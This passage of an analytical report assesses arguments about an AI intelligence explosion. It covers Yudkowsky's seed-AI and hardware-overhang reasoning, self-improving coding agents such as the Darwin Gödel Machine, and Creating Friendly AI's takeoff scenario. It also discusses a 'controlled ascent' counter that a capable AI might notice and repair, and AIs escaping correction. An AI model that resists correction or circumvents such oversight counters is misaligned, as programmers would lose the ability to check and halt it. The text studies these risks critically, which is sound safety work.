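Yudkowsky soon criticized the argument himself. In an open letter in *Nanotechnology* on 28 November, Yudkowsky (1996) repeated it with an 18-month doubling time, then called such arguments "totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic, because a doubling dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think. Within days he was defending the claim about subjective years as an "attention-catcher". He called it "memetic engineering" rather than philosophy, meaning that he had shaped it to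 spread an idea. A correspondent replied that the readers most worth reaching would notice the weak step and then doubt the rest.

In the letter, Yudkowsky also predicted the Singularity for roughly 2025. He put the brain at 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and computing power at the time at 10<sup>12</sup>. At one doubling every 18 months, computers would close the gap in 25 years, by about 2021, and the series would take three more years. The hardware forecast was good, since the fastest supercomputer of 2021, Japan's Fugaku, ran at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. But computing power did not become infinite in 2025, and matching the brain's estimated power had not by itself produced researchers who could take over chip design.

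This report grades the series as an argument from a mechanism, because it describes a feedback loop and a reader can check each step. The argument was not original, since Ray Solomonoff had discussed this kind of growth in connection with AI self-improvement in 1985, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that in natural finite systems, friction and outside limits usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody yet knows where that slowdown would begin when AI automates AI research.

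### Spare computing power in 2026

*From AGI to ASI*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published with academic colleagues in June 2026, also makes a much fuller case for the two advantages. It covers the path from AGI, an AI roughly as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks, to ASI, an AI that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. An AI can take in several books within seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. Its owners can copy it with everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly.

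In the list, Genewein and colleagues treat speed more carefully than the texts of 2001 did. An AI can think faster if its hardware runs successive steps faster or runs more steps in parallel, and they expect a major advantage even if the returns diminish. They also note that biological brains may have an advantage in energy use, because analogue computation could in principle be more efficient.

Their estimates of recent growth replace the guesses of 2001 with measured trends:

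- The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
- Spending on hardware for AI has grown by about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better methods have reduced the computation needed for a given result by about 3 times a year.

Multiplying these rates gives about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", the amount of computing that would have achieved the same result with older methods. Over ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. For each AI that people can run today, they could then run 10 billion copies, which is more than the number of people alive.

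Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI would fall at least fourfold every year. A job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Customer prices have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though competition between sellers accounts for some of that.

In its dispute with other forecasters, the Institute had contrasted ordinary progress, which might make an AI two or four times faster in a few years, with a sudden gain of hundreds or thousands of times from absorbed hardware. But if costs fall fourfold each year, the same budget buys 256 times as much after four years and 1,024 times as much after five. Ordinary progress would then supply the surplus that the Institute wanted the AI to find on the Internet, but over several years.

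A new AI might not have a large surplus of hardware on its first day. The developers of the largest models already train them on enormous installations, and the computation used in the biggest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. This is closer to Yudkowsky's sinking line, in which researchers use more hardware to make up for what they do not understand, than to a small program that starts running in a world full of idle machines.

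But training a model takes much more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that finishes training has another kind of surplus, enough computing power to run many copies. Suppose a developer trains a language model on 15 trillion words in 100 days. Learning from a word takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as producing one, so the same machines could in principle write 45 trillion words in the next 100 days, or about 5 million every second. If each copy writes 50 words a second, the machines could run 100,000 copies. If they are only a tenth as efficient at writing as at training, they could run 10,000.

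This argues from a mechanism that an overhang can exist today, on computers the developer already has. Those computers would not otherwise be idle, though, since the developer would have to give up training the next model to run all those copies. Genewein and colleagues name similar limits on their own forecast. More advanced AIs may need much more computation than current ones, and AI research and simulations may take up much of what becomes available. In contests such as defending computers against attack, both sides may use all the computation they can get.

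They also don't establish how much ability the added computation would produce. If each equal step in ability takes several times as much effective compute as the step before, as the chess ratings suggest, even a tenfold increase in effective compute every year produces only steady progress. If ability is instead proportional to effective compute, the same increase makes ability grow exponentially.

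The surplus in the example also consists much more of extra copies than of extra speed. Fifty words a second is perhaps twenty times as fast as a person talks, far below the millionfold speed-up on the Institute's page. A language model normally writes each word only after the words before it are fixed, so the developer can't finish one line of reasoning a thousand times sooner by starting another thousand copies, even though starting them is easy.

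## 2000 to 2002: an AI that redesigns its own mind

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to redesign its own mind as well as gain hardware and speed, which would leave that design unchanged. Between 2000 and 2002 he gave his best reasons for thinking that it could eventually do this redesign better than its programmers. The most original reason relied on the codic modality, the proposed sense for program code.

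### Seeing code

In the May 2000 message *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky wrote that he meant the comparison with vision to be exact. The visual cortex detects the edge of a knife, and other parts of the brain think about what a sharp edge is good for. Likewise, the codic cortex would detect features of code, from very simple ones up to qualities such as elegance, and the rest of the mind would think about their purpose. The codic cortex would not write programs.

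One of his examples was a missing check for a null pointer. A pointer holds the location of something in the computer's memory. A null pointer leads nowhere, so a program that follows one usually crashes. A human programmer has to work out whether this can happen. The AI would simply perceive that the check was missing, and whether the rest of the program guaranteed that no null pointer could reach that point.

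Yudkowsky suggested building such a sense by having the AI simulate each line of code on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. The results would give it a rough picture of what the line did. If a line was supposed to return the larger of two numbers, for instance, the AI might notice that the answer was wrong whenever both numbers were negative.

People read a program line by line and work out what each line should do. In all but the smallest programs, Yudkowsky wrote, they lose track of the code itself and reason from their idea of what it is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would see as much of the code at once as its working memory allowed.

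In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a sense for code "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" before beating people at programming. People never evolved this sense because their ancestors did not program. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has no visual cortex and paints one dot at a time.

Yudkowsky argued by analogy and gave no estimate of how much such a sense would help. Suppose a programmer spends half the day finding out what existing code does and the other half deciding what new code should do. Perfect perception would eliminate the first half and make the programmer twice as fast. The gain would be larger only if seeing the code clearly also led to better decisions, which it might.

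Later brain research partly supports his picture of human programmers. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) found that people understand code mainly with regions that serve many kinds of demanding thought. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* scanned 15 programmers with at least five years' experience. Reading code engaged a network that overlapped with the one for formal logic and was distinct from the language network.

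However, practice seems to give people some of what Yudkowsky thought they lacked. In *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code*, researchers could tell from brain activity which category of program a person was looking at. In several brain areas, they could do this more accurately for people who were better at sorting programs.

### Ten advantages of artificial minds

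In Part III of the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky listed ten advantages that he thought artificial minds would probably have over people. The first was a new sense, and he gave a reason for each.

| Advantage | Reason he gave |
|---|---|
| New senses | People have no sense for code, and their programs break easily |
| Mixing deliberate and automatic thought | A computer can move processing power from one part of a mind to another, which brains do poorly |
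| Observing and adjusting its own thinking | People cannot watch or control how they form memories or store concepts |
| Adding hardware | Computing keeps getting cheaper, and an impressive result might attract money for hundreds of times as much |
| Merging with other AIs | AIs could share thoughts and skills directly, and one large mind may beat several small ones |
| Different strengths in the hardware | Computers are good at exact calculation and at recording their own steps |
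| Very fast sequences of simple thoughts | Chips perform successive steps far faster than neurons do |
| Freedom from outdated drives | Evolution gave people tastes and moods that now conflict with their goals |
| Designs that evolution never tried | Evolution cannot make several changes that help only in combination |
| Recursive self-enhancement | An improvement to the AI also improves one of the AI's designers |

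In support of merging, he argued that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. He said people cooperate because nobody can build one big human.

He used the genetic code as an example of where evolution had left designs untried. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter words. There are 64 possible words, but they stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Evolution could in principle give a redundant word a new meaning, allowing new kinds of protein. But changing the meaning of one word would damage proteins throughout the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. A programmer, by contrast, can change the meaning of a symbol and update every use of it at once.

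The reasons vary in strength. Those about extra hardware, fast sequences of steps and designs beyond evolution's reach describe mechanisms that a reader can check. Several others mainly identify a human weakness. For example, people can't watch their own memories form, which leaves room for improvement, but an AI would benefit only if its designers knew which parts of its thinking to expose and the AI knew what to do with the information.

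Yudkowsky was cautious about the list, warning that the strengths of ordinary programs, such as immunity to boredom, would not necessarily carry over to a real AI, just as people do not have an amoeba's typical traits merely because they are made of cells. He also listed human advantages. The brain had far more computing power than any supercomputer of the time, its neurons had built-in support for recognising patterns, and evolution had probably put more design work into the brain's simpler levels than a team of programmers could.

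### Weak and strong self-improvement

The last item on the list differs from the others because it could increase all of them. Yudkowsky explained what was special about it in a mailing-list exchange with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was co-editing the book for which he wrote the paper. On 27 February 2002 he replied to Goertzel's admittedly crude division of self-modification into three kinds:

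- A brain keeps its basic learning methods but learns new high-level ways of learning and of representing knowledge, as human brains do.
- A brain can also alter its own neurons, for example by adding new chemical messengers.
- A brain can rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something entirely different.

Yudkowsky called the first kind "weak" self-improvement, or learning, and the other two "strong". In weak self-improvement, an outside process of roughly constant power works on a growing store of content. The parts of the store help one another, so the store grows faster as it gets larger.

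His examples included human culture and human evolution. In culture, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, as arithmetic helped people to develop physics, but the brains that do the learning have stayed the same. In evolution, genes for intelligence and language made further genes of that kind more useful, but the process of natural selection did not improve. In strong self-improvement, what is being improved includes the process that makes the improvements, so that process gets better too.

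Hanson had objected in 1998 that cultures change themselves. Under the new terms they do, but the change counts as weak. Whether it is weak depends, as in that dispute, on whether the improver is taken to be a scientist's brain alone or a scientist with notation, instruments and colleagues.

Culture and human evolution both grew roughly exponentially, but Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could safely infer the same of a seed AI. He concluded that its growth need not have an exponential lower bound early on or an exponential upper bound later, so it might start slower than any steady percentage rate and eventually become faster than any such rate.

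Suppose, using invented numbers, that human knowledge doubles every 35 years, and that the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the ability of whoever does the research. An AI with a hundredth of human ability would need 3,500 years for one doubling, while one with a hundred times human ability would need about four months. The same self-improvement loop is therefore far too slow to be useful at first and extremely fast later, and it doesn't explain how the AI gets from one stage to the other.

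Yudkowsky expected people to supply most of the early progress. In the paper he called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He described four stages through which it might develop:

1. The AI applies a fixed set of routines and uses them up, like an optimizing compiler.
2. The AI searches for improvements, but each further gain costs many times as much computing power as the last.
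3. The AI always has many possible improvements in view, though only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.
4. The AI's own improvements sometimes reveal new kinds.

He discussed separately the next stage, in which the AI would keep improving itself without programmers. He compared it to a row of dominoes, where whether each is close enough to knock over the next matters more than how hard any one falls. He admitted that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located", or how fast progress would be after it. The forecasts of 1998 were less frank about what was unknown.

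He was more confident that an AI would not stay at human level for long. He argued that humans were merely the first species intelligent enough to study intelligence, so it would be a great coincidence if a basic limit lay exactly at their level. That is a good argument against a natural limit there. But human programmers were to do most of the early work, and an AI might well slow down once they could no longer help it. That point would be near the programmers' own level, so a slowdown there would not be a coincidence.

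### Hall's objections

John Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, criticised the blind-painter argument in Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*. He began with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of working code every day until he learned about loops. A loop repeats other instructions, so this one idea let him replace thousands of lines with a few.

Hall's first objection was that people already improve exponentially at programming. He had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards. Later languages let him write in a few lines what had once filled a box of cards, and better methods of calculation had greatly sped up scientific programs. People made these gains by learning new ideas, without rearranging their neurons, and Hall had seen no argument that learning ideas was less effective than rearranging neurons.

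Hall also argued that programming needs the whole mind. Until the early 1980s, researchers in "automatic programming" tried to build systems that turned a written description into a finished program. One of his mentors, who had worked on the last such project, believed that it failed because a program could not understand the descriptions without general intelligence. Hall therefore doubted that a specialised organ could be much better at programming than the whole mind was at everything else.

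Finally, he thought the idea was tempting because much low-level programming is bookkeeping, which computers do far faster than people. The hard part is inventing concepts and understanding whatever the program has to deal with, and speed at bookkeeping does not carry over to that. To improve its own code significantly, he argued, an AI would have to outdo many of the world's cleverest people, each a specialist in one of the thousands of techniques the code used.

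A defender of Yudkowsky can answer some of this. The codic cortex was never supposed to program by itself. Yudkowsky had written that a sense is helpless without the rest of the mind, and a sighted painter may have no more general intelligence than a blind one. An AI could also learn everything people had discovered about programming and change its own machinery. It could begin with small parts of itself whose performance was easy to measure, so it would not have to outdo all the specialists at once. Yudkowsky noted that compilers had largely replaced people at writing machine code by doing far more work than any person would, even though a person could sometimes still do better on a short, critical piece.

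These replies do not settle the point about concepts. Fast bookkeeping lets an AI test more ideas, but the AI still needs a source for them. In 2000, Yudkowsky called this problem the missing "spark of creativity."

### Can a mind improve itself without limit?

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considered whether any learning machine could keep improving itself forever. He called this ability "universality" and distinguished it from the ability to build one's equal. People might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without either being able to build a more intelligent one.

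He gave three arguments against universality. First, every animal that learns has a clear limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Second, the self-improving programs written over half a century, including Eurisko, had all stopped improving. Third, any learner needs a bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what can be learned.

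On the other side, evolution also searches for improvements and should have stalled at single cells, but it did not. People spread across the planet while Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, kept nearly the same technology for 100,000 years. Hall found science the most convincing example. A scientist forgets, ages and gets stuck in one way of thinking, but the scientific community replaces its theories and seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn. If people could build a machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of such machines.

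He concluded that universality was possible but that an average human mind might fall just short of it. Unlimited self-improvement would therefore need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than many people imagined.

In Yudkowsky's terms, science is an example of weak self-improvement, because scientists have not redesigned their brains. Science is evidence that progress can continue for centuries, but not that a mind can rewrite itself indefinitely. Hall's community also needs members with different biases, so that some succeed where others get stuck, and copies of one AI may not differ enough. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave 55 programming tasks to a pool of 30 AI agents from one family of models. On 23 of the tasks a majority of the agents failed, and on some of those all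 30 did. They noted that models from different companies might fail more independently.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

For years after this debate, no program existed to test it on. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) still described recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical and considered it an open question whether any system could deliberately invent a more capable one. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed, in *Goedel Machines*, a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was useful, but in practice nobody can prove that a change to a complicated AI will help.

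Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They started with one coding agent, a language model that works inside an ordinary Python program. This surrounding program, often called a scaffold, gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round of the experiment went as follows:

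1. The system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent had some chance.
2. The parent studied the records of its own test results and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. The parent wrote the feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well.
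5. If the new agent could still edit code, the system added it to the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

The first agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a specific piece of text, and to have a model pick the best of several attempts. The first two changes gave the agents a better way to see and handle code, but they fell far short of a codic cortex.

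An agent could change its tools, its instructions and the way it organised its work, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Tests sorted good changes from bad, which Lenat had done by hand for Eurisko.

In a comparison that bears directly on strong self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never got better. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. Better agents made better changes to agents, which is a small case of what Yudkowsky had predicted. The improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the run, the original scaffold solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

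Whether the system counts as strongly self-improving again depends on whether the model is considered part of it. The scaffold improved itself, but the model stayed the same, like the brain in Goertzel's first kind of self-modification. The system had reached the third of Yudkowsky's four stages and showed signs of the fourth, since a few changes made many later ones possible. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so the improvement was far too slow to be called an explosion.

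### Its successors in 2026

Later systems choose more carefully what to change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how well their descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gave the agent more evidence about its mistakes by letting it compare its failures on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree.

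In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for choosing where an agent should improve itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure too.

| System | Test | First score (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, full test | 14.2 | 30.7 |
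| Hyperagents | Polyglot, full test | 8.4 | 26.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 93.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 78.3 |

The rows for the Huxley and Mendel machines come from a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who gave both the same language model and 24 rewrites each. That model was stronger than the 2025 models, which largely explains why the starting scores are higher. The gains did not always carry over to other tests. When Liu and colleagues moved the scaffolds from Polyglot to the harder SWE-bench Pro, the Mendel scaffold raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, but the Huxley scaffold lowered it slightly, to 13.3 percent. They could do only a few runs, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

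The hyperagents provide better evidence on whether a system can get better at making improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the system practise two jobs outside programming: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing rewards for training simulated robots. They then froze the part that makes improvements and had it build agents for a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original version of that part typically achieved no gain in 50 rounds, but the practised version achieved a substantial one. Among other things, the hyperagents had learned to keep a memory of earlier attempts and to track their own performance.

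Some of the gains were easier to achieve than they look. The first agent scored zero at judging papers because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the progress was learning to use that format. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

Tests of this kind could hardly establish it, because a score cannot exceed 100 percent and gains on any one test must eventually shrink. The Mendel machine can gain only about 7 more points on its Polyglot tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues generalised this, arguing that a system that revises its own work can escape diminishing returns only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 1998, when he argued that an AI would need a new list of ideas after each jump.

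They suspect that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set for a while. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation, then use it to check repairs it could not check before. But if the model ultimately limits what any scaffold can achieve, as they assume, the system must level off until someone changes the model. They proposed an experiment that would keep the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but have not run it.

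The evidence so far is mostly consistent with this account. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews it and concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates" and that the changes remain superficial. One reason is that models often fail to correct a mistake even when shown where it is. An AI that cannot judge its own changes needs an outside test for each one, so it improves only at what people know how to test.

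### How language models learned to program

Programming became one of the things AI does best, much as Yudkowsky had expected of a mind "native to the world of programming". Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems. Hall had predicted a different order in 2007, in which the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers.

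Developers built these models without a codic cortex, though. They trained general-purpose networks on enormous amounts of text and code, and the same network that writes a program also answers questions in English. This supports Hall's view that programming draws on the whole mind, and his mentor's view that a machine would have to understand language before it could program. It also counts against Yudkowsky's claim that programmers would have to design a sense for code before an AI could form useful concepts about it.

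Language models may have acquired something similar through training. They can take in thousands of lines of code together, and may have learned to detect many of the features that Yudkowsky wanted the codic cortex to extract. If so, such perception is useful, as he thought, but programmers did not have to build it. But the models' skill has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a special sense. People had already published a vast number of programs for them to learn from, and a computer can automatically check whether a new program works.

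Another difficulty is that Yudkowsky assumed in the 2002 paper that an AI's mind would consist of code it could learn to read. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the code that an agent can read is a fairly small program around a language model. Most of the ability is in the model's billions of learned numbers, which a sense for code would not make readable. To redesign that part of itself, the system would have to rewrite the program that trains the model and then train a new one, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues left for future work because it takes so much computing power.

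## June 2001: from three mechanisms to a takeoff in hours or weeks

In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* combined more hardware, faster thinking and self-redesign into one scenario. In it, a single seed AI begins to improve itself, becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, and obtains nanotechnology as fast as the physical work allows. Yudkowsky told designers to prepare for this scenario and said he expected it, but he supported the advice much better than the expectation.

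### The table of assumptions

Yudkowsky compared this advice to designing a toll bridge for the heaviest traffic it might carry rather than the likeliest, since a bridge designed for tanks can also carry minivans. Similarly, an AI that stays benevolent when it controls nanotechnology would probably stay benevolent if it only managed a city's traffic, but one that is benevolent when managing traffic might not remain so with nanotechnology. He therefore listed what a cautious forecaster would assume next to what a cautious designer should assume.

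| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious safety design |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI change itself? | Slowly, with human help or work in the real world | Quickly and by itself, perhaps with no human input or new experience |
| What does it need for a takeoff? | Nearly human intelligence | Self-modification, even without general intelligence |
| How long does the climb take? | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
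| How much do its mind and outlook change? | A little | Drastically |
| How much power does it have? | It is part of the world economy and must cooperate with people | It has its own nanotechnology and need not cooperate |
| Can people correct a failure? | Yes, someone can pull the plug | No, the first version must make no error that is beyond repair |

If an AI can change itself rapidly and on its own, no safety plan can rely on a person approving every change. If the AI rewrites its architecture overnight, its goals have to stay intact without the programmers there to check them.

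The assumption about an unintelligent start concerns programs like Eurisko. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat took a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched Eurisko on, because nobody had ever run such a system. He compared this to the fear during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and they took it seriously enough to write a paper with the calculations. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the risk from Eurisko at all. The comparison is a good reason to check in advance, but nobody could have written a similar paper about Eurisko, because there were no equations for how self-improvement spreads through a program, as there were for the physicists' problem.

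The table gives the length of the takeoff as "weeks or hours", and the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* gives it as "days or hours". Yudkowsky did not calculate the time in either place. It needs no calculation as a design assumption, just as an engineer can design a bridge for a certain load without predicting that the bridge will ever carry it.

An AI's goals are harder to preserve through drastic change than through gradual learning. For example, an AI could easily keep the goal of protecting people while it learned more about medicine, but it might lose that goal if it replaced the whole part of its mind that stored goals.

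Under the assumption about nanotechnology, an AI could make whatever it wanted from raw materials, so it would not need to treat people well in order to trade with them. This removes a common source of reassurance. A shopkeeper is honest partly because customers might not come back, but an AI's designers could not rely on its self-interest in this way.

The last row allows for imperfect programmers. Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain and wanted an AI that could correct the mistakes it inherited. Such an AI could fix a false belief about what people enjoy, but it might not be able to fix a goal of resisting all correction.

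He also recommended planning for unreliable hardware, an AI that could hide its thoughts, and programmers who had made basic philosophical mistakes. But he warned that designers can assume conditions so bad that the problem becomes impossible. If the first system to take off were stupid enough, he doubted that anything its programmers taught it would last.

### Preparing for a case and expecting it

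The stakes gave Yudkowsky another reason to design for the extreme case. An AI that controls traffic is responsible for a few million lives, while a superintelligent one could affect billions. Arithmetically, he wrote, a 0.1 percent chance of the superintelligent AI should count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. In 2001, 0.1 percent of the world's population was about six million people. He did not accept such arithmetic strictly, but he thought it showed that designers should consider stakes as well as probabilities.

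This argument works even if a takeoff is very unlikely, so it is not evidence that one is likely.

The argument also applies best to precautions that do no harm if the danger never comes. Goals that survive rapid change would be useful even if the AI improved slowly. Other decisions depend on how likely the danger is. Someone who expects a takeoff soon might hurry to build the first safe AI. That would be a mistake if there were decades to prepare and hurrying made the AI less safe. Yudkowsky faced such a decision and concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after computers became powerful enough for AI.

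Immediately after the discussion of cautious assumptions, he wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly because it was the cautious assumption and had the highest stakes, but also because "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". He attributed this scenario to "the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement" and referred readers to *General Intelligence and Seed AI* for the reasons.

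The best reason in *Creating Friendly AI* itself appears much later, in a passage on safeguards. Yudkowsky argued there that the point at which a takeoff becomes possible depends only on the AI's computing power and how well it rewrites its own code. Because computers keep improving while researchers work, the longer the researchers take, the less intelligent the AI has to be when the takeoff starts, and the more computing power it can exploit afterwards.

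Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeoff begins when computing power multiplied by skill at rewriting code reaches 100. On a machine with 10 units of power, the AI needs a skill of 10. If the researchers take so long that machines reach 100 units, a skill of 1 is enough. The AI then starts with much less skill but has ten times as much hardware to use once its code becomes efficient.

This argues from a mechanism that delay brings an earlier and faster takeoff. It assumes that computing power can make up for a lack of skill. Eurisko gives some reason to doubt this, because its changes to its own control code always produced bugs, and a faster computer would have produced them sooner. The argument also doesn't show how fast the takeoff would be. Yudkowsky remarked that a machine that fully exploited 2 GHz transistors could go a very long way in an hour. Such a chip runs about 7 trillion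 clock cycles in an hour, but he did not say how many cycles an improvement would take. On the grades used here, he argued from a mechanism that the climb would be fast, but only asserted that it would take weeks or hours.

He also expected a single AI, rather than a community of AIs, to go through the takeoff. His reason, which he repeated in 2002, was that people cooperate because nobody can build one big human. Human experience therefore can't show whether ten small minds would use a given amount of computing power better than one large mind. This weakens the case for expecting a community but leaves the question open.

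### From fast thought to fast construction

An AI that thinks quickly still needs equipment to build things. Yudkowsky thought it could get nanotechnology by designing proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many proteins work as tiny machines inside living cells. In 2001, commercial laboratories could already make DNA to order and use it to produce proteins. The difficulty was knowing which chain would fold into a useful machine. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI smart enough to solve the protein folding problem could have nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories filled its orders.

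He had described the same idea more vividly in an essay he last updated in 1999. According to the extract in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post about his forecasts, he imagined receiving 100K of information from the future, enough to specify a protein that would build a device to provide nanotechnology "overnight". On this view, people already had the equipment and lacked only the design, which a superintelligence could supply.

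The argument is weakest on how many experiments the AI would need. If the AI thought a million times faster than a person, a week's wait for a delivery would feel like 19,000 years, but the delivery would still take a week. If the first order worked, the AI would have its machines in about a week. If it had to test each batch before designing the next and needed 50 batches, it would take nearly a year. More thought between deliveries should reduce the number of batches, but nobody knows whether one would be enough.

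Later progress suggests that protein folding was not the only obstacle to the general-purpose molecular factories that Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them, but nobody has since used such predictions to build one of these factories. A defender could reply that predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a new machine, and that a superintelligence would do both, but then solving protein folding in the ordinary sense would not be enough.

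Once the first machines existed, the next steps might follow very quickly. Yudkowsky relied on *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, for designs of manufacturing systems that could copy themselves in less than an hour. The book also describes a one-kilogram computer that would perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, about 10,000 times Yudkowsky's estimate for the brain. He wrote in a footnote that a roughly human-level AI with such a computer would be a superintelligence.

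But self-copying would soon run into limits. Each of these computers would need 100 kilowatts. If their number doubled every hour, one computer would become nearly 17 million after a day, and together they would use electricity about as fast as the whole world generated it in 2001. The AI would need new power supplies and cooling as well as new computers.

Yudkowsky added that an AI probably would not need any of this, because an intelligence greater than ours would be enormously powerful even with existing technology. If he was right, the danger does not depend on his account of proteins. But this claim is harder to check than that account, because he did not describe what the AI would do instead.

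### Which claims depend on one another

Most of the assumptions in the table's right-hand column could be true without the others, though readers may be inclined to accept or reject them as a whole because together they describe a single event.

| Even if | It might still be false that | Because |
|---|---|---|
| An AI starts improving itself without general intelligence | It passes human level | Eurisko started and then stalled |
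| An AI thinks a million times faster than people | It improves quickly | It may run out of good ideas or have to wait for tests |
| An AI becomes superintelligent in weeks | It has nanotechnology in weeks | Laboratories and experiments take time |
| An AI has nanotechnology | Nobody can correct it | It may want people to correct it |
| Nobody can correct an AI | It took off quickly | People may gradually come to depend on it over many years |

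The last row matters for safety because an AI whose abilities grew over ten years could still become impossible to stop if people failed to notice the danger or relied on the AI too heavily. Yudkowsky's advice to get the first version right therefore doesn't depend on his estimate that a takeoff would take weeks or hours.

Conversely, the whole scenario is less likely than any one of its parts. Suppose five things have to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then about 33 percent. The scenario could still be the most likely of several possible futures, as Yudkowsky said it was, even with a 67 percent chance that something else would happen.

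### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky also planned for an AI that became able to take off before its programmers had finished designing its goals. He thought this could easily happen, because neither computing power nor skill at rewriting code depends on how well an AI understands benevolence. He intended the controlled ascent for this case, so that the programmers could catch up.

For a primitive AI, he had proposed a counter that would stop self-improvement after 50,000 changes in a day. In a more flexible version, the counter includes only changes that the programmers have not yet approved. They give approval by pressing a switch to confirm that the AI still looked all right half an hour ago. If the AI makes 1,000 changes a day and they press the switch every evening, the counter never reaches its limit. If it suddenly starts making 10,000 an hour, they can let it continue as long as they keep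 watching and approving. If they go home, it stops after about five hours.

A more mature AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and repair the apparent fault, so it would need a reason to stop. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to explain to it that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it less benevolent. Normally the AI would give long-term growth a high value, say +1,000. After 50,000 unapproved changes, that value would fall to −100, and after 51,000, to −10,000. The AI would keep its earlier improvements but would no longer want more. If it understood why the programmers needed to watch, it might even tell them about improvements the counter had missed.

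The pause would have to be short because another project might overtake the first. A team could wait two weeks if it had a six-month lead, but not if its lead was only ten days. Waiting would also become pointless once the AI understood people well enough to predict everything its programmers would tell it. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

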